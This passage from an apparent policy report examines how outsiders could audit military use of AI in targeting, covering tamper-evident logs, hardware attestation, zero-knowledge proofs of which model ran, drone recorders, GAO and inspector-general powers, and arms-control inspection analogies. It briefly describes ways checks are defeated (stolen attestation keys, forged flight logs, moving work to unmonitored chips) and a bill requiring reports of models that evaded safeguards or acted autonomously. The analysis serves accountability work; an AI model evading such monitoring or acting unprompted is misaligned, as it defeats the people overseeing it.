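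Even an honest record leaves out what the officer understood. According to Zhao, an approval may show that someone with the right account authorized a particular action, but not what that person knew or intended. Gubrud and Altmann's video would show that a hand pressed the button, but not whether the operator had thought about the target, although a gap of two seconds between the picture and the command would be hard to reconcile with such thought. The model's written reasoning has a similar weakness.

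### Proving which model ran

An auditor also needs to know that the log records the right model version. If version 9 chose the warehouses but the log lists version 8, rerunning version 8 will produce misleading results.

Attestation uses hardware to show an auditor which software was started. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. When software starts inside it, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

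The same signature can cover more than the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a record that lets a checker confirm that the approved model and instructions were loaded, that the model received the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody edited the output afterwards. For the warehouse request, an auditor could use such a record to confirm that the integrator's standing instructions had not changed and that the list on file is the one the model produced.

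The hardware's protection slows AI systems only modestly when configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured models, including one with 229 billion parameters (its numerical settings), answered requests 1 to 3 percent more slowly. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, and badly configured systems lost 30 to 40 percent of their performance. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

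There is good reason to doubt hardware attestation when the audited party owns the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD processors, using a device that sits on the memory connection and costs less than $1,000 to build. The keys included some used for attestation, and with them an attacker could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that version 8 is running when it isn't.

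The attack requires physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore considers machines in guarded data centers, such as those of cloud providers, much harder to attack. But guards are little help if they work for the organization under audit, so a military's own server room is about the worst place to rely on attestation alone. Attestation is better evidence where a cloud company controls the building or inspectors have sealed the machines.

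With a zero-knowledge proof, a checker does not have to trust the hardware. The proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model, which is a fingerprint of all its parameters. After the model answers a request, the operator computes a proof that the committed parameters produce that answer from that request. The checker can verify the proof without having the parameters.

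Computing the proof takes much longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The model had taken less than a tenth of a second to produce its response. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites about 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs, and called the cost orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability.

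Two systems published in November are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that price, proving 1,000 requests that led to strikes would cost $64.

The other is FlashProve, from Anthropic. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which only about 16 billion are used for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the method as a way for users to check that a reply came from the promised model rather than a cheaper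 substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the company describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

Both systems have limits that would matter to a military. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply and handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, too few for a request with several intelligence reports attached. Solberg's system covers whole replies and up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters. It also works only for a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. In one test, that version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The military would have to use the rewritten version from the start.

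A cleared auditor who has a copy of the model can rerun the request, which takes about as much computation as running it once. The new answer may differ slightly from the recorded one even if everyone is honest, because the results of ordinary AI arithmetic depend on details such as how many requests the chip handles together. Proofs are more useful for a checker who may not have the model.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) note in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof ties an answer to the committed parameters, not to any outside reference model. The developer would therefore have to confirm that the commitment matches the version it delivered. Neither a proof nor an attestation would reveal whether the analyst had also asked a different model on another machine.

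### Recorders on weapons that lose contact

A disconnected drone can't deposit a hash when it fires, so the military should deposit one before launch. The hash would cover the mission file, the model version, the area where the drone may attack and the name of the approving commander, and it would remain as evidence whatever happened to the drone.

A drone can easily store records during a flight. Half an hour of video compressed to five megabits per second takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone with a chip that applies legal rules before each maneuver. The chip stores its verdicts and attestations offline and returns them when the drone reconnects. The paper leaves lethal weapons for later work. They are a harder case because many attack drones never return with their records.

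If the enemy captures the drone, it gets the memory card and any key on board. Cryptographers have worked on this problem for decades, and *AIREP* (2026) cites research by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey on protecting records on a machine that an attacker later takes over. In a typical design, the drone uses a new key for each entry, computes the next key by hashing the current one, and then erases the current one. A captor who finds the current key can't use it to read or forge earlier entries. But whoever holds the first key can compute all the others. If the military unit that operates the drone holds it, the unit could forge the record of the whole flight, so an outside party should hold the key that seals the entries. The military can keep a separate key for reading them.

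A drone that will explode has to transmit its evidence first. A 32-byte hash sent just before impact would be useless without the record it came from, so the drone would have to send the record too, which might be just a few images, the coordinates and the time. It can't do this while it is jammed or keeping radio silence.

The delay between landing and upload gives the unit another opportunity to tamper with the records, because it has the kind of physical access to the drone that was used to defeat the secure processors. An upload deadline would help, as would a register of launches in which every drone must be recorded as returned, expended or lost. If a unit normally loses one drone in 20 but reports losing half of those flown on disputed missions, an auditor should ask why.

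The flight recorders that airliners have carried for decades are a partial precedent. They run automatically, the crew doesn't write the entries, and accident investigators read them afterwards. But a flight recorder can survive a crash that destroys the aircraft, while any recorder on an attack drone sits close to the explosive charge. An airline also wants searchers to find the wreck, whereas an army may prefer that nobody finds its drone. The biggest difference is that outsiders may be unable to tell whether they have all the records, because a strike in a remote area may be known only to the military that carried it out, whereas everyone knows there is a recorder to look for when an airliner crashes.

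### The minimum contents of a record

The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for many high-risk systems from December 2027, but it exempts military uses. According to Zhao, the Act also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A draft internet standard for AI agents has a similar gap, since it requires a log of the action requested but not of details such as the recipient. A comparable military log would show that an officer approved a strike but not which building was the target.

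*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent logs include inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* adds the human who authorized the action and the result of any policy check. Together with Gubrud and Altmann's fields, these suggest a minimum for military use:

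| Field | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Serial number, time and previous hash | Whether anyone deleted or reordered records |
| Exact versions of the model, standing instructions and settings | Whether the approved version ran, and what it answers when rerun |
| Full request, with every attached report and its date | Whether the intelligence was old or incomplete |
| Full answer, including refusals | What the model proposed before anyone edited it |
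| What the screen displayed, including warnings, and for how long | Whether the officer opened the evidence |
| Operator, commander, and the exact target and weapon they approved | Whether someone with authority approved this strike |
| Rule in force, with its version | Whether the strike was a breach |
| Weapon's serial number, aim point and time of release | Whether the strike matched the approval and the munitions count |
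| Later findings about the damage | Whether anyone examined the result |
| Writer of each entry, and any known gaps | Which facts rest on one party's word |

The software should mark a missing entry as missing and never fill in a default. A blank approval field might mean that nobody approved the strike or that the network failed for a minute. An auditor may be able to find out which from another party's record of approvals, but would have no reason to look if the software had filled in "approved".

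## Which public bodies already have a right to look, and how well does it work?

A sealed and complete record helps outsiders only if one of them can make the military open it. Four American institutions outside the operational chain of command have some power to do that: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon's inspector general, the Pentagon's operational test office and the committees of Congress. All four employ people with security clearances, but none appears to have published an examination of how officers used a language model to choose targets.

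### GAO's right to records

GAO is Congress's audit agency. It has about 3,500 employees and does not answer to the president. Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code requires every federal agency to give GAO information about its activities and spending, and lets GAO inspect the agency's records. If the agency refuses, the head of GAO can demand the records in writing, report the refusal to Congress and the president after 20 days, and sue after another 20 days.

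The exceptions to GAO's power to sue for records could cover much of military AI. GAO can't sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute protects. The president or the budget director can also stop a suit over records of internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. If an analyst asks a model to find warehouses that might hold missiles, the log of that request and the intelligence reports attached to it could well fall under the intelligence exception.

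The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a right to sue for agency records, but that right is weaker than it looks. In 2002 GAO sued for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A federal judge ruled that the head of GAO had no standing, and GAO did not appeal. GAO normally gets documents by negotiating with agencies, which want to avoid conflict with Congress. The public sees less than GAO does. For example, GAO's 2022 public report on the Pentagon's AI planning left out material that the Pentagon considered sensitive.

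GAO cannot order an agency to change anything. It makes recommendations and lists each one as open until the agency has acted. Agencies sometimes do act. The Pentagon agreed with a recommendation in the 2022 report, and GAO closed it after the Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy in November 2023 that included GAO's principles on data, governance, performance and monitoring. But that strategy didn't bind the next secretary, Hegseth, whose own strategy of January 2026 put speed first. GAO had also recommended a timeline for defining the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partially agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 GAO had received nothing further.

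### What ten officials told GAO

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is a rare outside look at the Pentagon's AI projects. A Senate committee asked for it in 2024. It covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memo set out the approach's six tenets, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

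The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO examined ten, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the participants as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed each participant about one project between June 12 and August 14, 2025.

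NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four respondents said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes words this answer more strongly, saying that no requirements matched the tenets. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not.

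The three who did not know are a concern for future audits, because an auditor may find no monitoring data if nobody arranged to collect it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange to collect it. The ten components had made more progress on written guidance. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities.

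GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The respondents were also describing their own projects, and an official can honestly report planned monitoring without knowing whether it will happen.

The survey closed five months before Hegseth's AI strategy, and well before the Iran war and the classified-network agreements of May 2026. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, but the survey answers describe the Pentagon as it was in the summer of 2025, 14 months before publication.

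Czyz pointed out to NPR that the tenets GAO checked against come from a memo, not a department instruction, so an official who ignores them has not necessarily broken a rule. The department's approach has also changed since then. According to GAO, Hegseth's strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without a vendor's limits on lawful use, so a team could comply by removing those limits.

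Few people at the Pentagon work on the program full time. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten positions in the Responsible AI Division of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Since August 2025 the whole office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic and is pressing for faster adoption of AI. Of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

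Bot Mutiny quotes two survey responses relevant to sealed networks. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. So the military has some difficulty seeing how the model works, just as the developer has difficulty seeing how the military uses it.

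GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither as of October 22, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. GAO set no deadline and has no power to impose one.

### An inspector general the secretary can stop

The Pentagon's inspector general is better placed than GAO to examine a particular strike. The office had about 1,800 employees before the federal job cuts of 2025, and the law entitles it to all of the Pentagon's records. It can also subpoena documents from contractors. If Palantir's software logged an analyst's request, the inspector general could demand the log from Palantir as well as from the command.

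But section 408 of title 5 places the inspector general under the secretary's authority when an audit requires sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets. The secretary may then forbid or halt the audit if necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must report any such decision to congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must give them reasons. An audit of AI targeting would need operational plans and intelligence from the start, so it could go ahead only as long as the secretary allowed it.

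The office also can't subpoena testimony from federal employees. In December 2025 it reported on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss coming strikes in Yemen. Hegseth had declined an interview but sent a written statement. The office had a right to all records, but Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the evaluators relied partly on the copy that The Atlantic had published.

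President Trump fired the Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Future inspectors general would presumably consider this when deciding whether to criticize a program the secretary favors.

The Defense Department's inspector general has already examined AI, though not its use in operations. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness* (2025) covers how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys the technology. It calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed to act or proposed a remedy, and "closed" only when the inspector general has verified the correction. When the report came out, one of its recommendations was closed and another was only resolved. The distinction is useful for any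 auditor because an agency can take years to carry out a recommendation it has agreed to.

### Half a test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of weapons before the military buys them in quantity. Congress created the post in 1983 to be independent of the people who develop and buy the weapons. The statute gives the director access to all the records and data the job requires, and doesn't list grounds for refusal. But the director works for the secretary of defense, who controls the office's staff and budget.

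In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Each service does have its own operational testers, but they work for the service that wants the weapon. The director's office is supposed to check their plans and tell Congress when the results are poor, and it now has about half as many people to do this while the number of AI systems is growing.

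The director's one strong power is to delay production. A major weapons program cannot go beyond limited initial production until the director has reported on its tests to the secretary and Congress. The Pentagon can still go ahead after a bad report, but it has to do so knowing the findings. This works well for a missile, which spends years in development and then changes slowly. It works less well for a language model rented through a cloud contract, because there is no production to delay and the version in use may change every few months. The office tests systems before or between operations, so its findings would not show whether an officer opened the evidence before approving a particular strike.

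### What Congress can learn by asking

The armed services and intelligence committees have the broadest powers of the American bodies. They can subpoena records and witnesses, write binding rules and refuse to fund a program. Members can see classified information because of their office, and their staff can obtain clearances. No statute exempts military operations from a subpoena, but presidents claim executive privilege, and departments can delay. A court case may outlast the two-year Congress that started it. Each committee has only a few dozen staff to oversee a department that spends about a trillion dollars a year.

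The Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations, even without a subpoena. This requirement doesn't cover strikes inside a declared theater of active armed conflict, where the military is most likely to use AI to pick hundreds of targets. The Pentagon also doesn't have to disclose in the notice whether software helped choose the target.

A member of Congress acting alone can request information but cannot compel an answer. On July 6, 2026, Senator Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, sent Hegseth ten sets of questions and gave him two weeks to answer (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full contract language agreed with each of the eight companies on the classified networks, including changes proposed during the negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection, how it checks AI-generated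 targeting information, and whether it analyzes bulk data about Americans.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an answer. It may have sent a classified one, since Warren asked for unclassified replies only where practicable. But an earlier letter, in March, also produced no details, and Republicans controlled the committee that could have issued a subpoena.

Congress also depends on regular reports that the Pentagon writes about itself. Fortune (2026) put the number of mandatory reports at about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Emil Michael has praised AI for greatly reducing the time it takes to write them. This is a sensible use of AI if someone checks the facts. Without that check, AI errors could end up in the reports Congress receives, including those about errors in military AI.

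### A bill that lets the Pentagon see the companies

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill contains 18 pages of duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

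Companies would have to report who has access to a model's weights (its parameters) and how they protect them. They would also report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, each company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model.

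This would help the Pentagon, which told GAO that vendors' models are opaque. Banks wants the Pentagon to see enough to stop insider threats, while Gillibrand worries about powerful AI entering military use without guardrails. But the companies would send their reports to the Pentagon, and the duties Vincent describes would not require anyone to tell a company, a committee or the public what a command had asked a model to do.

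Even the reports on model behavior could miss problems on air-gapped networks. The seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is material, and a developer may never find out what its model does on such a network.

Banks has also worked on insider-threat reporting in the annual defense authorization bill, according to the description of a Fox interview. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published negotiated text of the bill on December 8, and the House released its own version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed.

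The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the test office, the availability of that office's annual reports, and an alternative testing pathway for some programs. It also includes a pilot program for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. No section heading in that title mentions having anyone outside the Pentagon audit military AI use.

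An earlier draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program to report, track, analyze and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon. Jacqueline Brown, of the law firm Wiley Rein, called the program the first of its kind. It would bind the Pentagon only if Congress enacts it. As described, it would mainly help the Pentagon learn from its own mistakes, but an incident register would be one of the first things an outside auditor asked for.

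Congress can also require agencies to follow an auditor's advice. One section of the House bill deals with carrying out GAO's recommendations on the F-35 fighter. In October, GAO suggested that Congress consider doing something similar for its earlier recommendations on AI.

### Inspectors who can open the system themselves

Unlike American law, British and Dutch law lets inspectors examine some secret systems directly and choose what to look at, so they depend less on what an agency decides to hand over.

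In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, oversees how intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies use intrusive powers such as interception and hacking. The commissioner also inspects the Ministry of Defence. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, these bodies must provide every document the commissioner requires and give reasonable access to their technical systems. An agency can't refuse because the material is too secret. The commissioner must avoid jeopardizing operations or unduly impeding the effectiveness of the armed forces, but the commissioner, rather than the agency, decides when that is a risk.

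The inspectors visit an agency, choose a sample of its warrants and internal approvals, and read the reasons staff recorded at the time. They question the staff who made the decisions. For large databases, they can look at individual searches and check whether the analyst's stated justification is sound. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner. The annual report goes to the prime minister, who must publish it but can remove passages that would harm national security.

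The commissioner's office has more leverage than GAO because one of its judges must also normally approve a minister's warrant for the most intrusive powers before it takes effect. If an agency breaks the rules, the judges can refuse further warrants until they are satisfied that the problems have been fixed.

This leverage mattered in 2019, when MI5, the domestic security service, admitted that it had not properly controlled the copying, storage and deletion of intercepted data. The commissioner sent inspectors and made MI5 explain how it would protect material from future warrants. But MI5 had told the commissioner only in February of that year, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that there had been serious failings since late 2014. Inspectors had the legal right to look at the system, but nobody had told them about the failings, and their regular inspections missed the problems for more than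 four years.

The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) oversees both the civilian service and the military one, the MIVD. Its lawyers and technical specialists can log in to the services' systems, search files and interview employees, and the services can't refuse them on grounds of secrecy. CTIVD publishes its reports, sometimes with a secret annex for ministers and parliament.

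For years, most findings on lawfulness by CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence review committee, were only advice. But it could issue binding decisions on complaints, and in 2022 it upheld one from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the two Dutch intelligence services to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept longer than the law allowed. Much of the data was about people the services had no interest in. Since July 2024, a temporary law has also let CTIVD order the services to stop certain cyber operations and destroy the data. These orders can be appealed to the country's highest administrative court.

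With the same access to a classified AI system, an inspector could pick the analyst's warehouse request from a list, open the attached reports and see how old they were. No company would learn the targets, and the military could not choose a flattering sample. Inspectors would still need a complete log and some knowledge of AI, and the MI5 case suggests they would also need tips from insiders.

Neither body has a general mandate over military targeting. The British commissioner monitors compliance with rules on detainees held overseas and can check whether an agency lawfully intercepted the call that led to a strike, but cannot review whether a commander should have approved the strike. A parliamentary committee has looked at one such case, the 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. The committee complained in 2017 that the government had withheld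 key submissions to ministers.

CTIVD can examine work somewhat closer to a strike because it oversees military intelligence. In 2016 it published a review of the MIVD's contributions to targeting. But it doesn't oversee the rest of the armed forces. In 2020 the newspaper NRC revealed that an army unit had been gathering information about Dutch society during the pandemic without a proper legal basis. The unit did not belong to the MIVD, so CTIVD had no authority over it.

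The Netherlands had to create a special commission to examine its 2015 airstrike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, which killed at least 70 civilians. The commission reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the attack. Later that year, the defense ministry found strike-related footage that it had thought was lost.

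## Could independent or foreign inspectors be admitted without exposing secrets?

British and Dutch inspectors hold clearances from their own governments, which can prosecute them for a leak, whereas a foreign inspector may report to a rival that wants the secrets. Rivals have nevertheless admitted each other's inspectors to missile plants and chemical sites, and scientists have designed ways to check a nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. In each case, negotiators or scientists had to find a narrow question that an inspector could answer without seeing everything else. Such a question is hard to find for a model that helps choose targets.

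### Living at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Making sure that neither side built more was harder. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. A stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside.

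The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and watch the factory gates day and night for 13 years. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The Americans could not enter the factory. They measured the vehicles that came out and could inspect any big enough to carry a banned missile. The SS-25s left in launch canisters. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened. They also had an X-ray scanner, CargoScan, for measuring a missile stage through the canister wall.

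The inside of the factory and most of the SS-25's design stayed secret, but a dispute over the scanner nearly ended the arrangement. Soviet officials feared that it would reveal more than the treaty required, and in March 1990 the plant shipped missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments then agreed on detailed procedures for using the scanner. Each side accepted the inspections partly because it got the same access in return, which a company or charity that wants to inspect the Pentagon cannot offer.

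Inspectors at a factory gate can check only the missiles that pass through it. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling the Americans. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Inspections had ended in 2001, but the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory would probably have missed this missile anyway because another company designed and built it elsewhere. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

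### Covered equipment and switched-off computers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They visit both commercial plants and military sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Any of the 193 member states can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host must admit the inspectors unless the OPCW's executive council votes by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours to stop the inspection.

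Managed access makes such a sweeping right tolerable. These rules let a host hide its secrets while the inspectors check the agreed point. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else a plant makes. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

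The host is also allowed to delay inspectors for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them inside the perimeter. During that time, someone has to record the vehicles leaving the site, since a truck could carry the evidence away.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would risk a diplomatic quarrel and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Routine inspections depend heavily on what members declare. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet UN and OPCW investigators concluded that its government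 had used sarin in 2017.

Managed access would need new rules for AI. Chemical inspectors can do their job with the computers off, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. The host could still cover the names of sources or the coordinates in an intelligence report and leave its date visible. Inspectors could then check whether the intelligence was old, but not whether the building in the report was a school.

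### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A nuclear warhead gives off radiation, and an inspector with a good detector could learn a great deal about its design. An information barrier is a computer that sits between the detector and the inspector. It takes the secret measurement, answers a question the two sides have agreed on, and erases the data.

American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. The machine measured the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a closed container. It checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount, along with three other properties. The visitors saw only red and green lights.

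The host worries that the box will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light. One answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which one to take apart. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser went further in 2019 and built a detector system around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. The chip is too old for anyone to have tampered with its design in anticipation of warhead inspections, and it has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

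In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret in the first place. (Barak is the researcher who later defended OpenAI's classifiers.) The inspector wants to know whether a warhead matches another that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose that neutrons fired through the genuine warhead would produce Tᵢ counts in detector i. Before the test, the host secretly loads that detector with M − Tᵢ counts, where M is a number both sides know. The warhead under test then adds Sᵢ counts, for a total of

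M − Tᵢ + Sᵢ

If the two warheads are the same, every detector ends up at about M and the inspector sees a blank picture. If someone has removed part of the plutonium, the difference shows in the picture. To keep the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. A fake then has at best an even chance of passing each round, and less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten rounds.

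No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead was dismantled. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on one from 1996 to 2002 and then let the project lapse. Even with a barrier, inspectors learn nothing about warheads that the host never brings to the test.

The idea could also apply to the logs of a military AI system. A program that both sides had examined could read the log inside the classified network and release a single answer, such as whether every strike had an authorized officer's approval. The inspector would not learn the targets. But the answer would be only as reliable as the log, and someone would have to turn the rule into a question that a program can decide. A program could check whether an authorized officer approved a strike, but not whether the officer thought about it.

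### The price of the Red Cross's silence

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gets into military prisons by promising to keep its findings confidential. In a war between states, the Geneva Conventions oblige the parties to let it visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. In other conflicts it has to negotiate access. Its delegates ask to see every detainee, speak to them in private, record their names and make repeat visits. They normally report only to the detaining authority.

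In October 2003, delegates from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visited Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, and found detainees kept naked in empty, dark cells. They broke off the visit and asked for an explanation. A military intelligence officer told them this was "part of the process". The ICRC protested to the American authorities but not in public, and guards went on abusing prisoners that autumn. The public learned of the abuse from leaked photographs in April 2004, and of the ICRC's findings in May, when somebody leaked its report.

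The ICRC has a serious defense for not going public. If it had gone to the newspapers in October, it might have lost access to thousands of other detainees, and it said the Americans had acted on some of its requests. Confidentiality also lets the ICRC threaten to speak out if private appeals fail, and it did speak out about Myanmar in 2007.

The confidentiality of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes it harder for anyone else to hold jailers responsible. Prisoners' families and legislators don't see its reports. Courts usually can't get the evidence either, because an international tribunal ruled in 1999 that a former ICRC employee could not testify about what he had seen at work. Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee the ICRC full access. It first met 14 prisoners from the CIA's secret jails in 2006, after the United States had moved them to Guantánamo Bay.

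An observer of military AI who reported only to the military, in confidence, could reduce harm but would not provide an audit that outsiders could act on. For example, the observer might tell a general that officers approve targets without opening the imagery. The general could fix that the same week, which might save people in the next building on the target list. But the developer would not learn that its model had contributed to a mistake, and the public would not learn that a mistake had occurred.

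### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. It fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a fast drive can copy it in less than two minutes. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could stop a truck, but no gate inspection would reliably catch that card. Watching a model being deleted also proves less than watching a missile being cut up, because other copies of the model may exist. Even if inspectors confirm which model a command uses, they don't know what it will use the next day.

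Chips are easier to find because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a big data center draws as much electricity as a city. But inspectors can't tell from a count of chips what they are used for, because the same chip can serve a hospital and a military targeting cell on the same day.

Chemical inspectors face a version of this problem because some chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, are used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. But a plant needs time and different equipment to switch from one product to the other, and it may leave traces that an inspector can find. A chip that switches from a military task to a civilian one keeps no trace of the first unless someone has arranged to record its work.

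Biological weapons may be the closer comparison, since ordinary laboratories can do much of the forbidden work. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning these weapons, arguing that inspections would endanger national security and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The treaty still has no inspectors. The Pentagon could make the same argument about AI, which would involve more secrets and give inspectors less to find.

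### Proposals for checking AI between states

Most work on AI verification addresses a different fear, that a rival state will train or widely deploy a dangerously capable model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes the most detailed layered scheme, which has six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

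A military could evade several layers of verification at once by moving the forbidden work to a building with no monitored chips and staffing it with people it trusts. Baker and colleagues think states could "eventually" verify compliance, but warn that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested.

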